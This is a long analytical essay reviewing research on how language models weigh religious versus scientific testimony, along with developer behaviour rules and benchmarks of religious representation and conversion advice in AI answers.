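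An AI should therefore be less confident when its answer depends mostly on its starting trust. In the healing example, again with invented numbers, suppose the AI gives the friend's starting probability of 90% a one in ten chance of being the better one, and the oncologist's 1% a nine in ten chance. Its own starting probability that prayer healed the woman is then the weighted average, 9.9%. Averaging is safe here because the AI does it before considering the warmth. The warmth, with its likelihood ratio of about 1.7, raises this probability to about 16%, compared with 1.7% if the AI had started from the oncologist's figure alone.

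The "one in ten" is also a judgement that training shaped, and the friend will think it far too low. The AI has no neutral way to prove him wrong. But the estimate that matters for the woman's next appointment depends much less on that figure, because the second scan still showed a tumour, and both the friend and the oncologist accept the scan.

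## How language models weigh spiritual and scientific testimony

A model that has learned from both believers and sceptics will weigh their testimony in some way, whether or not its developers considered how it should. One way to test this is to attribute the same claim to different speakers and compare the model's responses. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, did this in three experiments on six models from five companies: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.3.

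The first two experiments adapt earlier experiments on people. Each model answered once as itself and once posing as a participant in the original study, given that person's religious background and other details. Guan could then compare the second answer with the real person's.

### Nonsense from a scientist and from a guru

In the original version of the first experiment, Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, showed 10,195 people in 24 countries some solemn but meaningless statements. One invited them to "explore the cosmos itself as an interface between faith and empathy". Each person read one statement from a scientist and one from a spiritual guru. (The researchers chose a guru because a priest or an imam would have belonged to a particular religion.)

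People in all 24 countries found the scientist more credible than the guru, by an average of 0.70 points on a seven-point scale. Very religious people also favoured the scientist, though by a smaller margin, whereas the researchers had expected them to favour the guru. According to *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs*, the gap was widest among atheists, while religious participants tended to find significance in what both speakers said.

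Guan took 301 of these participants, who had rated the scientist at 4.34 and the guru at 3.69, and gave the same statements to six models. Each model answered both as the participants and as itself, which made twelve comparisons. The guru was rated higher in ten of them, and the other two were practically ties. When the models posed as participants, the guru's lead was never more than 0.84 points. When they answered as themselves, it was sometimes much larger. Qwen and Llama gave the scientist the lowest possible rating every time and the guru between 4 and 7.

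Guan then rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, so that the first one was about how to "measure the vacuum itself as an interface between entropy and symmetry". This is no more meaningful than the original, but now the scientist was rated higher in ten of the twelve comparisons. Most of the change came from the guru's rating, which fell every time. The scientist's never rose by as much as a point. Nobody has tried the physics version on people, so we don't know whether they would also rate the guru lower.

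The models' ratings are partly defensible, because the descriptions presented the scientist as an authority on particle physics and the guru as an authority on world religions, so a physicist talking about faith and empathy is outside his field. But expertise can only make a statement more credible if it has some content. Qwen's lowest rating for the scientist seems right, and it's hard to see what the guru could have known that would justify a 4.

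The models may also have interpreted "How credible do you find this statement?" as "Does this sound like something the speaker would say?" rather than "Is it true?" That interpretation would produce much the same ratings even if the models gave gurus no authority.

### When the expert says "it's a mystery"

The second experiment is about what happens to a belief when an expert can't explain it. Davoodi and Lombrozo (2022), in *Varieties of Ignorance*, studied a largely Christian sample of 2,524 Americans. As they expected, they mostly found that people treat ignorance differently in religion and in science. "It's a mystery" is a natural answer when someone asks how God answers prayers, but an odd one when someone asks how the moon causes tides. People also saw ignorance as a greater threat to science than to religion.

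In the part that Guan adapted most closely, participants named one of their religious or scientific beliefs whose workings they couldn't explain, and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7. They then imagined asking a trusted expert who shared the belief how and why it was true. The expert answered either "It's unknown" or "It's a mystery", and the participants rated their confidence again. The table gives the average change in confidence, with the range across the six models.

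| Belief and answer | People | Models posing as those people |
|---|---|---|
| Religious, "unknown" | −0.61 | −0.63 to −0.12 |
| Religious, "mystery" | −0.61 | −0.25 to +0.09 |
| Scientific, "unknown" | −1.00 | −1.24 to −0.61 |
| Scientific, "mystery" | −1.13 | −1.58 to −1.01 |

The models started with about the same confidence as people and reacted to science in roughly the same way, though somewhat more strongly. They differed most clearly when told that a religious belief is a mystery (second row), which lowered real people's confidence by more than half a point but barely lowered that of the models imitating them. Guan also asked three of the models to rate their confidence twice with no expert in between. Their ratings barely changed, so the drops in the table aren't a side effect of repeating the question.

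This may be because the models gave the answer that religious writing recommends. Davoodi and Lombrozo quote a Catholic monsignor who holds that mystery is something to accept and even appreciate, and a model's training data will include a lot of similar writing. Believers have presumably heard the same teaching, yet they still feel a little less sure when an expert has no explanation. If so, a model may be good at reporting what a tradition teaches about doubt but poor at predicting how its members doubt. Someone who asks an AI how her Catholic mother will take some news wants the prediction.

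When the same models answered as themselves, they gave the religious beliefs average ratings between 2.1 and 3.4, and the scientific ones between 5.5 and 6.1. Since the models were quite doubtful of the religious beliefs themselves, a general reluctance to question religion doesn't seem to explain why they portrayed believers as nearly unshakeable.

The order of the questions also mattered. When Haiku simulated participants, its confidence in science fell by 0.83 points if science came first and by 1.95 if it came after religion. However, the gap between science and religion was about as large when Guan asked about each in a separate conversation.

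### Two river forecasters

Neither of these experiments shows whether a model can *learn* to trust someone about spiritual matters. The third experiment tests this, but there is no human version to compare it with.

In the invented village of Harrow, two residents, Oren and Teo, each make a weekly forecast, such as whether the ford will be too deep to cross on Sunday. The model sees a log of their forecasts and the outcomes over twenty weeks. One man was right 18 times and the other 10 times, the number expected from tossing a coin. Guan swapped the names so that neither man was always the good forecaster.

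Something then happens in the village, and one of the men explains it. For example, a fever comes every summer, and he says either that it starts in the goat pens or that the spirits of the burial ground send it. There are eight such pairs of explanations. In another, the hens stop laying because of either a fox or a ghost. The model rates how likely the explanation is to be true, from 0 to 100, and is never told the answer. The key measure is how much higher the rating is when the good forecaster gives the explanation than when the poor one does.

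The first column of figures below shows this difference for a new forecast about the river, to check that the model used the log at all. The second and third show it for natural and spiritual explanations. The last two come from a variation described later.

| Model | New river forecast | Natural cause | Spiritual cause | Natural cause, as villager | Spiritual cause, as villager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
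| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 25.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 | 26.2 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 | 25.9 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 | 13.1 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 | 14.8 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 4.4 |

In five of the models, the better forecasting record added between 18 and 30 points to a natural explanation and less than 6 to a spiritual one. Llama used the record almost only for new forecasts. It gave the good forecaster no advantage even on other facts about the same river, such as whether the ford used to be deeper.

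The natural explanations still gained more in all six models when Guan repeated the comparison in log odds, which corrects for one possible cause of the gap, the spiritual claims' low starting ratings. The models rated those claims between 0 and 7 out of 100 before anyone endorsed them. Testimony strong enough to raise a claim from 50% to 75% would raise one at 4% only to about 11%, so a small change in points can reflect a fair amount of trust. The log-odds correction is imperfect because it treats every rating below 2 as a 2.

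As a better check, Guan made the spirits more believable by telling the models that they had lived in Harrow all their lives, and that everyone there knew that the river, the mill and the burial ground had spirits. Ratings for the unendorsed spiritual claims rose to between 26 and 63. The last two columns of the table show how much the forecaster's record raised ratings in this version. For Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5, it still had a far larger effect on claims about natural causes, although there was now plenty of room for the spiritual ratings to rise. DeepSeek had a smaller gap in the same direction. Qwen's gap disappeared, so its original result probably came from ratings stuck at the bottom of the scale. As before, the record had no effect on Llama's ratings for either kind of claim.

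Guan also varied how the good forecaster explained his predictions, while keeping his record the same. In one version he said he read a marked post in the water every morning, and in another he said the river spirit showed him what would happen. The models trusted him about 5 to 18 points less on natural causes when he credited the spirit than when he credited the post. In the original version of the village, crediting the spirit barely increased their trust in him on spiritual causes. When he credited the spirit, GPT-5 even rated his natural explanations slightly lower than those of the man whose forecasts were no better than chance.

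The spirit may be only part of the reason for this. Guan also gave five of the models a third account, in which the forecaster had an intuitive sense of the river. Haiku and Qwen rated him at least as low for intuition as for the spirit, so they may give lower ratings to any method that nobody can check. GPT-5 and DeepSeek rated him lower for the spirit than for intuition.

Only Sonnet clearly gave more weight to the good forecaster's record on spiritual explanations when that record seemed to be about spirits. When Sonnet answered as a villager, his advantage on those explanations was 20.8 points if he credited the river spirit and 2.0 points if he used the post. Sonnet did not rate spiritual claims as more plausible overall in either case.

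### Whether the boundary is a mistake

Nyāya philosophers argued from the success of medical texts to the reliability of scripture that nobody can check. Language models mostly don't make this inference. That is defensible, because someone's skill at predicting a river is little evidence that they know what the dead are doing.

But being good at predicting a river is also little evidence of knowing why hens have stopped laying. If only relevance mattered, the record should have done little for the foxes too, yet it added about 20 points to natural explanations on average. One possible defence is that the record shows the man is observant. If he watches the water carefully, he may watch the henhouse carefully too, and he could have seen a fox there. Most people think he couldn't have seen a ghost, so on this defence being observant wouldn't make his claim about one more credible.

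That seems broadly right for the original version of the village, though the man's record should also make all his claims a little more credible, because it is some evidence of his honesty and good sense. It works less well for the villagers. Suppose spirits exist and everyone knows it, and a man who says that a river spirit advises him is right 18 times out of 20. Someone guessing would do that well about once in 5,000 attempts, so he is getting information from somewhere. In that village a spirit is a plausible source, and his claim about the spirit in the orchard deserves more weight than a claim from a neighbour with no such contact. Sonnet gave his claim more weight, but Haiku, GPT-5 and DeepSeek didn't, and they seem too rigid unless one thinks that a river spirit would know nothing about orchards.

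In our own world the inference is much weaker, because the man may simply know the river well and describe his knowledge in the terms he grew up with. His success is just as likely on that explanation, so it gives no reason to prefer the spirit. Describing it that way also gives no reason to think him a worse observer, as the Thunderbird stories of the 1700 earthquake show. The models' discount still had some justification, because it applied to fevers and blights, where he had shown no skill, and someone who wrongly credits a spirit with his forecasts might also wrongly blame one for a fever.

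The models may have been sorting by vocabulary rather than judging relevance. In the text they learn from, spiritual words usually appear near spiritual speakers, and technical words near scientists. A model that had learned this pattern could produce most of Guan's results without weighing any evidence. The first experiment fits this explanation especially well, because changing the vocabulary of a meaningless statement was enough to change who sounded credible. Sonnet's result fits it in part, since "spirit" then appeared both in the forecaster's method and in his claims. But other models given the same words didn't respond that way, and word matching alone wouldn't explain why the villager's setting affected Sonnet's result so much.

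Guan's second possible origin is the later stage of training, when developers teach a model to respect people's faith and to be careful about evidence in science. Researchers could test this by comparing a model before and after that stage. To tell whether models respond to relevance or to vocabulary, they could give one forecaster a good record on predictions about spirits, in a story where spirits make predictions come true, and another a good record on predictions about natural events. If the models judge relevance, they should give each forecaster more credit on his own subject, however plausible the claims were initially.

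DeepSeek's ratings show that a model can have a worse flaw than the boundary. When Guan asked about religious claims from outside the village, such as whether God answers prayer, DeepSeek rated them 31.5 points higher when they came from the good river forecaster than when they came from the bad one. Ratings from Haiku, Qwen and Llama hardly differed between the two forecasters, which is surely the better response.

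These results rest on very few test materials. The first experiment has two statements in each vocabulary, the third has eight pairs of explanations from one imaginary village, and the villager version collected only one answer to each question. The spiritual material consists of New-Age phrases, mostly Christian beliefs, and some ghosts in rural settings. Four of the models answered with little or no reasoning in the first two experiments, and developers have since replaced all six models.

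### From ratings to real sources

The models in Guan's experiments also gave numbers rather than advice, and a model's stated opinion of a source can be a poor guide to how it uses that source. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models of that time two web pages that disagreed, for instance about whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer, and recorded which page each model's answer followed. When they asked the models to rate how convincing a page was, the ratings did little to predict which pages the answers followed.

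The models' answers mostly agreed with the pages that looked most relevant to the question. Adding scientific references to a page, or rewriting it in a more neutral tone, made no difference or hurt slightly. Adding a line at the top saying the text was about the question helped a good deal. The models were from GPT-4's generation, and the experimenters had removed web addresses, dates and headings, so the models had little information about each page except its text.

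More recent experiments put the source's name back in, and it has a large effect on what models choose. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on pairs of news stories, research papers or products that differed only in their stated source. Larger models had strong preferences and mostly favored the same sources. Their preferences also depended on the subject, much as they did with Guan's scientist and guru. When choosing papers for a seminar, models picked one from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if the topic was health and 19% of the time if it was computer vision.

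This is sensible if only the journal's name differs, but more worrying if the content also differs and the model still chooses by name. Khan and colleagues gave models three real articles on each of 3,855 events, one each from the left, the centre and the right, and asked them to choose one. Most of the larger models leaned towards left-leaning and centrist outlets. Swapping the outlets' names between articles noticeably changed the models' choices, and a right-leaning article did better under a centrist newspaper's name. Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect and sometimes made the lean stronger.

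Khan and colleagues also tested a simple version of the vocabulary explanation by counting how often each outlet's name appeared alongside the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text. The counts didn't predict the rankings. Fox News had a high count and a low rank, while CNN and the BBC had the reverse. They tested only one phrase, and a model could have picked up an outlet's reputation in subtler ways, but the result suggests that the preferences don't depend only on which words appear together.

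When people cite a pilgrim or an elder in a dispute, it matters more how models rank *kinds* of source. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 models pairs of conflicting facts and found a fairly consistent order, with governments first, newspapers next and individuals last. All the models preferred a fact with a named source to one without. Many people would rank sources the same way for a population figure, but the ranking is a poor one for what happened in a shrine or at a feast, where the individual was present and the government wasn't. It is unknown whether models keep to it in such cases.

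Newer models may have stronger preferences for particular sources than older ones. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) studied how models choose among search results for academic papers, shopping and accommodation. All 12 models favoured some sources over others, and their preferences were largely the same. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences.

A model can have strong preferences between sources and still weigh them badly. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. They then told each model that a certain news site gave a particular answer, which was either correct or two or three times too high or too low, and asked again. A model that weighs sources well should change its answer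 more for a reliable site than for an unreliable one. On a scale where 0 means that reliability made no difference and 1 is a perfect match, the models scored between 0.02 and 0.06. The site's popularity affected their answers about twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were small.

When Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate each site's reliability first, the ratings agreed moderately well with those of independent raters, which suggests the models had some information about the sites. Reliability then had more influence on their answers, but the models still only partly used their own ratings. Larger and newer models were better at recognising when a claim would bring them closer to the truth, but no better at taking its source into account.

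This looks inconsistent with Harrow, where every model preferred the better forecaster. The most likely reason is that the prompt in Harrow included the log, whereas the models in the other experiment had to recall a website's reputation without being told to. If so, an AI may weigh a pilgrim's or priest's testimony more sensibly when the user describes how reliable that person has been, and on which subjects. Ashkinaze and colleagues scored each site's reliability once for all subjects, and acknowledge that a source can deserve trust on some claims and not others. Guan's village was meant to address this limitation.

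### Telling what someone believes from what is true

When the woman with the tumour says "I believe the prayer healed me", she is reporting a belief as well as making a claim about her tumour. An adviser who doubts the claim still has to acknowledge that she holds the belief. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) found that language models often failed to do this. In one of its 13 tasks, a user says that she believes something false, for instance that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis, and then asks whether she believes it. The correct answer is yes, because she has just said so, but many models answered as if she had asked whether the belief was true.

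An enlarged version of the study with 24 models appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. The newer models in it recognised a false belief 95% of the time when it belonged to a third person, such as "James", but only 62.6% of the time when it belonged to the user, according to *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025). So they could tell a belief from a fact, but they seem to have treated a user's own false belief as something to correct. That is a reasonable habit in an assistant, but it gives the wrong answer when the question is whether the user holds the belief. The Science Media Centre's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify* lists GPT-4o and DeepSeek among the models tested, and newer models have since replaced these too.

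A retest supports that explanation. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave the knuckle-cracking kind of question to ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and varied the wording in 18 ways. With "I believe", the models did 28 percentage points worse on false claims than on true ones. With "I vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points, and with "I seriously doubt", the models did better on false claims. Among the five largest models, accuracy on false claims stayed fairly high when the user was at most 80% confident, but fell by 18 to 48 points when the user was "100% confident".

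Where the models wrote out their reasoning, Nguyen and Salim could see that checking facts led to errors. On false claims, the models that checked the fact answered correctly only 25% of the time, compared with 76% for those that didn't. Telling the models not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81% for the four phrases that express a positive belief, such as "I think" and "I am certain". The models were able to do the task, but they were mostly judging whether the claim was true instead. Nguyen and Salim didn't test the leading companies' closed models, which may do better.

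Every statement in these tests was plainly true or plainly false, so the tests don't show how a model responds to "I am certain that God healed me". But people often state religious convictions with the kind of certainty that caused the most trouble. Forbidding an AI to check facts would be a bad general remedy, because the woman may also be certain that her tumour has gone, and she needs to be corrected about that. She could reasonably expect an adviser to understand that she believes both claims, and to dispute the one that her second scan contradicts.

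## What developers tell models to do, and how models answer religious questions

When the woman with the tumour writes that God healed her, the model's reply depends partly on what its developer has told it to do. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a long document about how their models should behave, and train the models to follow it. The US government has its own rules for the models it buys. All three sets of rules require models to follow the evidence but barely explain what counts as evidence.

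### What the rules take for granted

Anthropic published its document, which it calls a constitution, in January 2026. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, include honesty among the ethical standards that Claude should generally put before helpfulness. They mostly prefer explaining their reasons to the model over giving it fixed rules, partly because a narrow rule can have broad side effects. Suppose they taught Claude always to recommend professional help when people discuss emotional topics, even when this did the person no good. They worry that Claude would learn to care more about covering itself than about the person. (A rule never to give an opinion on religion could presumably backfire in the same way.)

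One of the constitution's honesty standards is that Claude's confidence should match the evidence and sound reasoning, even when official scientific or government bodies disagree. In the spring of 2020, this would have allowed a model to believe people with long COVID even though the official recovery time for mild cases was two weeks. But the friend from the shrine could accept the standard too, because he thinks scripture and the pilgrims' recoveries are evidence. The standard covers how confident a model should be once it knows what the evidence is. To decide what counts as evidence, the model presumably relies on how people used the word in its training text.

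The constitution also lets Claude answer within a framework. If someone asks what a tarot card means, Claude can explain the card without discussing whether tarot predicts anything. The context makes clear that Claude is describing a practice, and the user can still ask whether the practice works. Anthropic wants Claude to take more care where someone could get hurt, as with alternative medicine.

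Tarot is an easy example because hardly anyone would mistake an explanation of the Hanged Man card for Claude's own forecast. It is harder to answer a question like "Can my grandmother hear me when I pray to her?", because an answer given within a religious framework could mislead someone who wants to know whether their grandmother can actually hear them.

Claude should also offer several perspectives where a question lacks empirical or moral consensus. Whether there is a consensus depends on whose views are counted. Oncologists largely agree about why tumours shrink, but adults in general would agree much less, since a great many believe that God sometimes intervenes.

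OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the rules in the earlier February 2025 version. One is "Assume an objective point of view", which users could override, for example by asking for a one-sided essay. In that version, OpenAI wanted models to describe significant views fairly, "particularly those supported by reliable sources", and to give each view attention in proportion to its support. On most moral questions, models were to set out laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side.

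The proportion rule is a sensible protection against false balance, but it depends on which sources count as "reliable". A Nyāya philosopher would have counted the Veda as a reliable source. Wikipedia's neutrality policy uses very similar language, and Wikipedia's volunteers have spent years arguing in public about which sources are reliable for which claims. Unlike the Spec, Wikipedia has a list of the results, which anyone can read and dispute.

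*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests that OpenAI uses to check whether its models follow the Spec. These tests can show that a model described the views OpenAI would consider significant, but not that OpenAI picked the right ones.

The US government has gone furthest towards making this sort of language binding. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, under which federal agencies should buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second forbids slanting answers towards "ideological dogmas", with diversity, equity and inclusion as the example.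 In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into contracts, and to ask sellers for documents about the model and a way for users to report bad answers.

Neither the order nor the guidance gives a method for telling reliable information from unreliable. Some other federal laws are more specific. For example, the Native American Graves Protection and Repatriation Act of 1990 lets tribes seeking the return of ancestors' remains from museums rely on oral tradition and folklore as well as archaeology and biology. If an agency used a chatbot to help assess such a claim, the order would probably leave the chatbot's developer to decide whether a sacred history contributes to "historical accuracy".

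Companies and governments could at least say which standards of evidence they have chosen, and for which questions. It would be unfair to demand that they prove those standards, since nobody seems able to do that without circular reasoning. Anthropic has less excuse than the others for not stating its standards, because it wants to explain its reasons to Claude.

Vagueness has an advantage, though. People with very different standards can all accept the word "evidence", whereas a list of what counts would immediately cause disputes, whether it included scripture or left it out. The disadvantage is that the model then decides what counts case by case, where nobody can see it doing so.

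Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* that the two companies' documents also contain almost nothing about religion. OpenAI's researchers were more direct in their October 2026 analysis of religious requests. According to The Christian Post, they said that AI shouldn't be an arbiter of religious truth or a replacement for spiritual guidance, and that those roles belong to "individuals, religious leaders, and congregations". Even a company that refuses to judge religious claims can end up with a view about who should judge them. Many believers would agree that AI shouldn't have these roles but disagree about how to rank the three groups that should. A Catholic would normally place the bishops' teaching above her own reading of scripture, and many Baptists would not.

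### Whether answers mention religion at all

With so little in the rules, a model's habits on religious questions must come mostly from the rest of its training. Wingate and colleagues belong to a consortium of four universities with religious roots: Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva. They asked 27 models 150 everyday questions, such as "How to practice forgiveness?", and had another model check each answer for any mention of a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader. On average, only about 8% of answers included one.

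The researchers compared this with what people expect. They surveyed 1,125 American adults, who each rated ten questions for whether they would expect an answer to refer to religion. Axios gives the results for three topics:

| Topic | People expected religion | Models mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Ethics, such as lying to friends | 45% | 5% |

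These gaps are large partly because of how the team chose the questions. It began with 343 and kept the 150 where people's expectations and the models' answers differed most. This selection would produce a gap even if people and models had agreed on average. People's ratings were also higher than the models' across all 343 questions, so selection doesn't explain the whole gap, but the size of the gap can't be taken as typical of everyday questions.

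An earlier step also favoured religion. Most of the questions came from a pool of about 1.2 million candidates in real ChatGPT conversations. The researchers instructed models to keep only questions for which a good answer would probably include religion or spirituality. The researchers therefore built in a judgement about what answers *should* contain before they asked anyone else.

"Expected" is a strong word for the survey responses. The typical rating was 3 out of 5, which meant "maybe", and the paper treats an average of 3 as enough to show that people expected religion in an answer. The questions were also about "conversation between two ordinary people", not chatbots. A man might well expect his neighbour to mention God after a funeral and still be relieved if ChatGPT doesn't.

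Popular expectations also vary by population. More religious respondents expected more religion, though even the non-religious gave moderate ratings. A survey in Sweden would presumably find lower expectations than one in Indonesia, even with the same questions. Still, models may differ from nearly everyone. *Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests* describes an analysis by The Economist in which OpenAI's models came out more secular than respondents in any country.

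One of the paper's examples shows where this measure fails. When asked "How old is the universe?", GPT-5.4 answered that it is about 13.8 billion years old and listed the measurements behind the figure. Wingate and colleagues count this as an omission because the answer leaves out creation narratives and the views of young-earth creationists. Many respondents did expect religion to come up, but their expectation is not evidence that the universe is any younger. A model could mention what some believers hold if the user seemed interested, but presenting a young earth alongside the measurements as a rival estimate would be false balance.

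The other example came from someone who thought they had made a lot of mistakes in the past year. GPT-5.4 suggested a list of practical steps and, for serious cases, talking to a therapist, counsellor, "spiritual advisor" or mentor. The researchers regret that it didn't mention confession or repentance, which seems a fair criticism, since many people find these helpful. (They also scored the answer as containing no religion at all, although their rubric gives credit for a passing mention of a religious leader.)

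A model can tell a widower that hospitals have chaplains without taking a view on whether God exists. The case for mentioning religion is therefore stronger where religion is a source of help than where it competes with other accounts of the facts. The benchmark scores both kinds of omission alike, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap is worth closing.

The paper is also inconsistent about when models leave out religion. Its summary says models bring up religion for abstract questions about death and truth but rarely for practical troubles such as grief. Elsewhere it reports relatively high scores for grief, which matches the Axios figures, where grief had the highest published rate at 16%. Only ten of the 150 questions were about grief, so either pattern could easily be due to chance in which ten were chosen.

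Publicity for the study made stronger claims than the paper. Wingate and colleagues say explicitly that they don't interpret their results as anti-religious bias. But one of them, the Rev. John Paul Kimes, told the press about AI that "actively excludes religious voices", and Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026) announced "significant biases and gaps". The data don't show that anyone decided to exclude religion. The models may simply have learned to give the kind of advice found in magazines or on counselling websites.

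### Asking about conversion in both directions

A second team from the same consortium wanted a measure that doesn't depend on what the public expects. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) told 20 models about a user who had belonged to one religion all their life and now felt drawn towards another, and asked for the model's thoughts. They repeated the question with the religions swapped. The 14 groups they used, which included atheists and agnostics, made 91 pairs and therefore 182 questions. GPT-5.4 rated how far each answer encouraged the change, from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging). Six people checked 28 of the answers, and their ratings were usually within a point of GPT-5.4's.

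Israelsen and colleagues don't mind whether a model encourages people to convert or urges them to think again, as long as it treats everyone alike. For each religion *r*, they compared *J*, the average rating when people wanted to join it, with *L*, the average when people wanted to leave:

asymmetry = average of |*Jᵣ* − *Lᵣ*| over all the religions

Every model showed some asymmetry, and Grok 4.20 showed the most. Overall, models were warmer about joining the Catholic Church, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism than about leaving them. The reverse was true of atheism, agnosticism and the Jehovah's Witnesses. The Claude models tended to discourage conversions in general, while the others tended to encourage them.

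Models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured Buddhism, while GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 disfavoured it. These differences cancel out in the average across all 20 models, which looks neutral. That average doesn't describe what users experience, because a person uses one model at a time.

"Favoured" is also a relative term here, because every question about joining one religion is a question about leaving another. Suppose a model gives a 1 to anyone who wants to become a Jehovah's Witness and a neutral 4 to everyone else. The Witnesses then score 1 for joining and 4 for leaving. Each of the other 13 groups scores 4 for joining but only about 3.8 for leaving, since one of the 13 ways to leave is to become a Witness. All 13 therefore look slightly favoured, even though the model was neutral about joining them. Something similar may help explain the result for atheism, since models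 were quite supportive of people who wanted to become atheists but more supportive of atheists who wanted to join a religion.

Jehovah's Witnesses are the hardest case for the symmetry yardstick. By odds ratio, models supported joining them 67% less than joining the Catholic Church. When a Jewish user felt drawn to the Witnesses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned of "a well-documented history of failed prophecies" and of the serious psychological harm that former members report, and the judge gave this answer a 1.

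Israelsen and colleagues accept that such an asymmetry need not be a bias, and mention the commitment a religion requires and its openness to new members as possible reasons for it. Checkable facts about each religion may be another. The Witnesses' publications raised end-times expectations about 1914, 1925 and 1975 that were not met, and people can check those failures whatever their own standards of evidence. Members who leave also often lose contact with relatives who stay, which anyone thinking of joining would want to know. A Witness who wants to become Jewish needs different information, such as that many rabbis traditionally discourage converts at first. If a model had to be equally encouraging in both directions, it would have to treat each religion's checkable record as having a likelihood ratio of 1.

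Asymmetry between answers is still a good warning sign. When it appears, reviewers should check whether the model applied the same test to both religions. Sonnet told a Catholic who felt drawn to Buddhism that "Many people romanticize Buddhism", and asked whether they had explored Catholic contemplative traditions thoroughly. Both points are reasonable, provided the model makes equivalent ones to a Buddhist drawn to Catholicism. Likewise, a failed prophecy should count against any group that made one. The ratings can't show whether the model applied the same test, because two answers can both get a 3 for quite different reasons.

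Some of the published excerpts look like mistakes regardless of how the models answered users moving in the opposite direction. Llama 4 Maverick advised a Catholic who was drifting towards agnosticism to explore their doubts through prayer, scripture and conversations with spiritual leaders. These would provide evidence only from the tradition whose reliability the person was questioning. Gemini 3.1 Pro told a Hindu that Bahá'í teachings "beautifully expand upon the spiritual truths you already know". A model could report that Bahá'ís see their faith as fulfilling earlier religions, but Gemini endorsed both religions by calling the user's beliefs "truths".

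Differences between models, including which religions each one favoured, explained about 36% of the variation in ratings. Israelsen and colleagues suspect that these differences come from the later stage of training, in which companies shape a model's behaviour, because they doubt that raw training text alone would produce such different patterns. This is plausible, but the companies' training data may also differ, and they don't publish it.

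### Marking answers against one tradition's teaching

Judging answers by expectation or symmetry leaves out whether they are good by a religion's own standards. Other research starts from those standards, including *Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026* (Graham and Noble, 2026), published by two evangelical organisations. It tested 46 models on Christian theology and ethics, knowledge of the Bible, and how much they encourage emotional attachment.

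The models averaged 2.3 out of 5 on ethics. When the question included a phrase such as "in Christianity", the average rose to 3.9. For example, one version of a question asked whether adultery is wrong if your spouse fully consents, and the other asked whether it is wrong *in Christianity*.

The two versions of the ethics question ask different things, so the lower score doesn't necessarily show that the models are ignorant of Christian ethics or hostile to it. When the question names the religion, it is about what a tradition teaches, and an atheist and a bishop could agree on the answer. When it doesn't, it is about what is actually wrong, and a model that always gave the Christian answer would be asserting Christian ethics to everyone. Graham and Noble don't expect this of secular companies. Ignorance is also unlikely because the models scored higher than humans on multiple-choice questions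 about the Bible and did much better on ethics once the question named the religion. The size of that jump mostly measures how far a model's default ethics are from Graham and Noble's, and they report that the distance is especially large on sex.

The first edition of The Gospel Coalition's *AI Christian Benchmark*, in 2025, was small, with seven scholars assessing seven platforms' answers to seven questions. The benchmark recommends answering questions about each tradition "from the consensus of its adherents" and inviting the user to consider other perspectives. That is a good standard for "What is the Gospel?", which is about Christianity. But the consensus of Christians adds little to an answer to "Was Jesus a real person?", because nearly all historians say yes on evidence that atheists also accept.

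The standard of reporting consensus fails for the question "Did Jesus rise from the dead?" because the question names no tradition. The Christian consensus is that he did, and the Muslim consensus is that he never died on the cross, so a model has to choose which to report. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI Christian Benchmark IF20 Presentation 1* (2026) reports that, across seven questions, two of the seven platforms nudged users towards Christianity, two nudged them away, and three gave pluralist answers. The organisers had expected little variation because the models learn from similar data.

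Graham and Noble regard pluralism as an unhelpful default and propose a "principled pluralism" in which every tradition gets to present its core beliefs accurately and in depth. This would teach users more than a list of one-line summaries ("Christians believe this, others disagree"). But an in-depth account of ten traditions is too long for a short question, and a user who wants to know whether the resurrection happened would still have to work out which tradition to believe.

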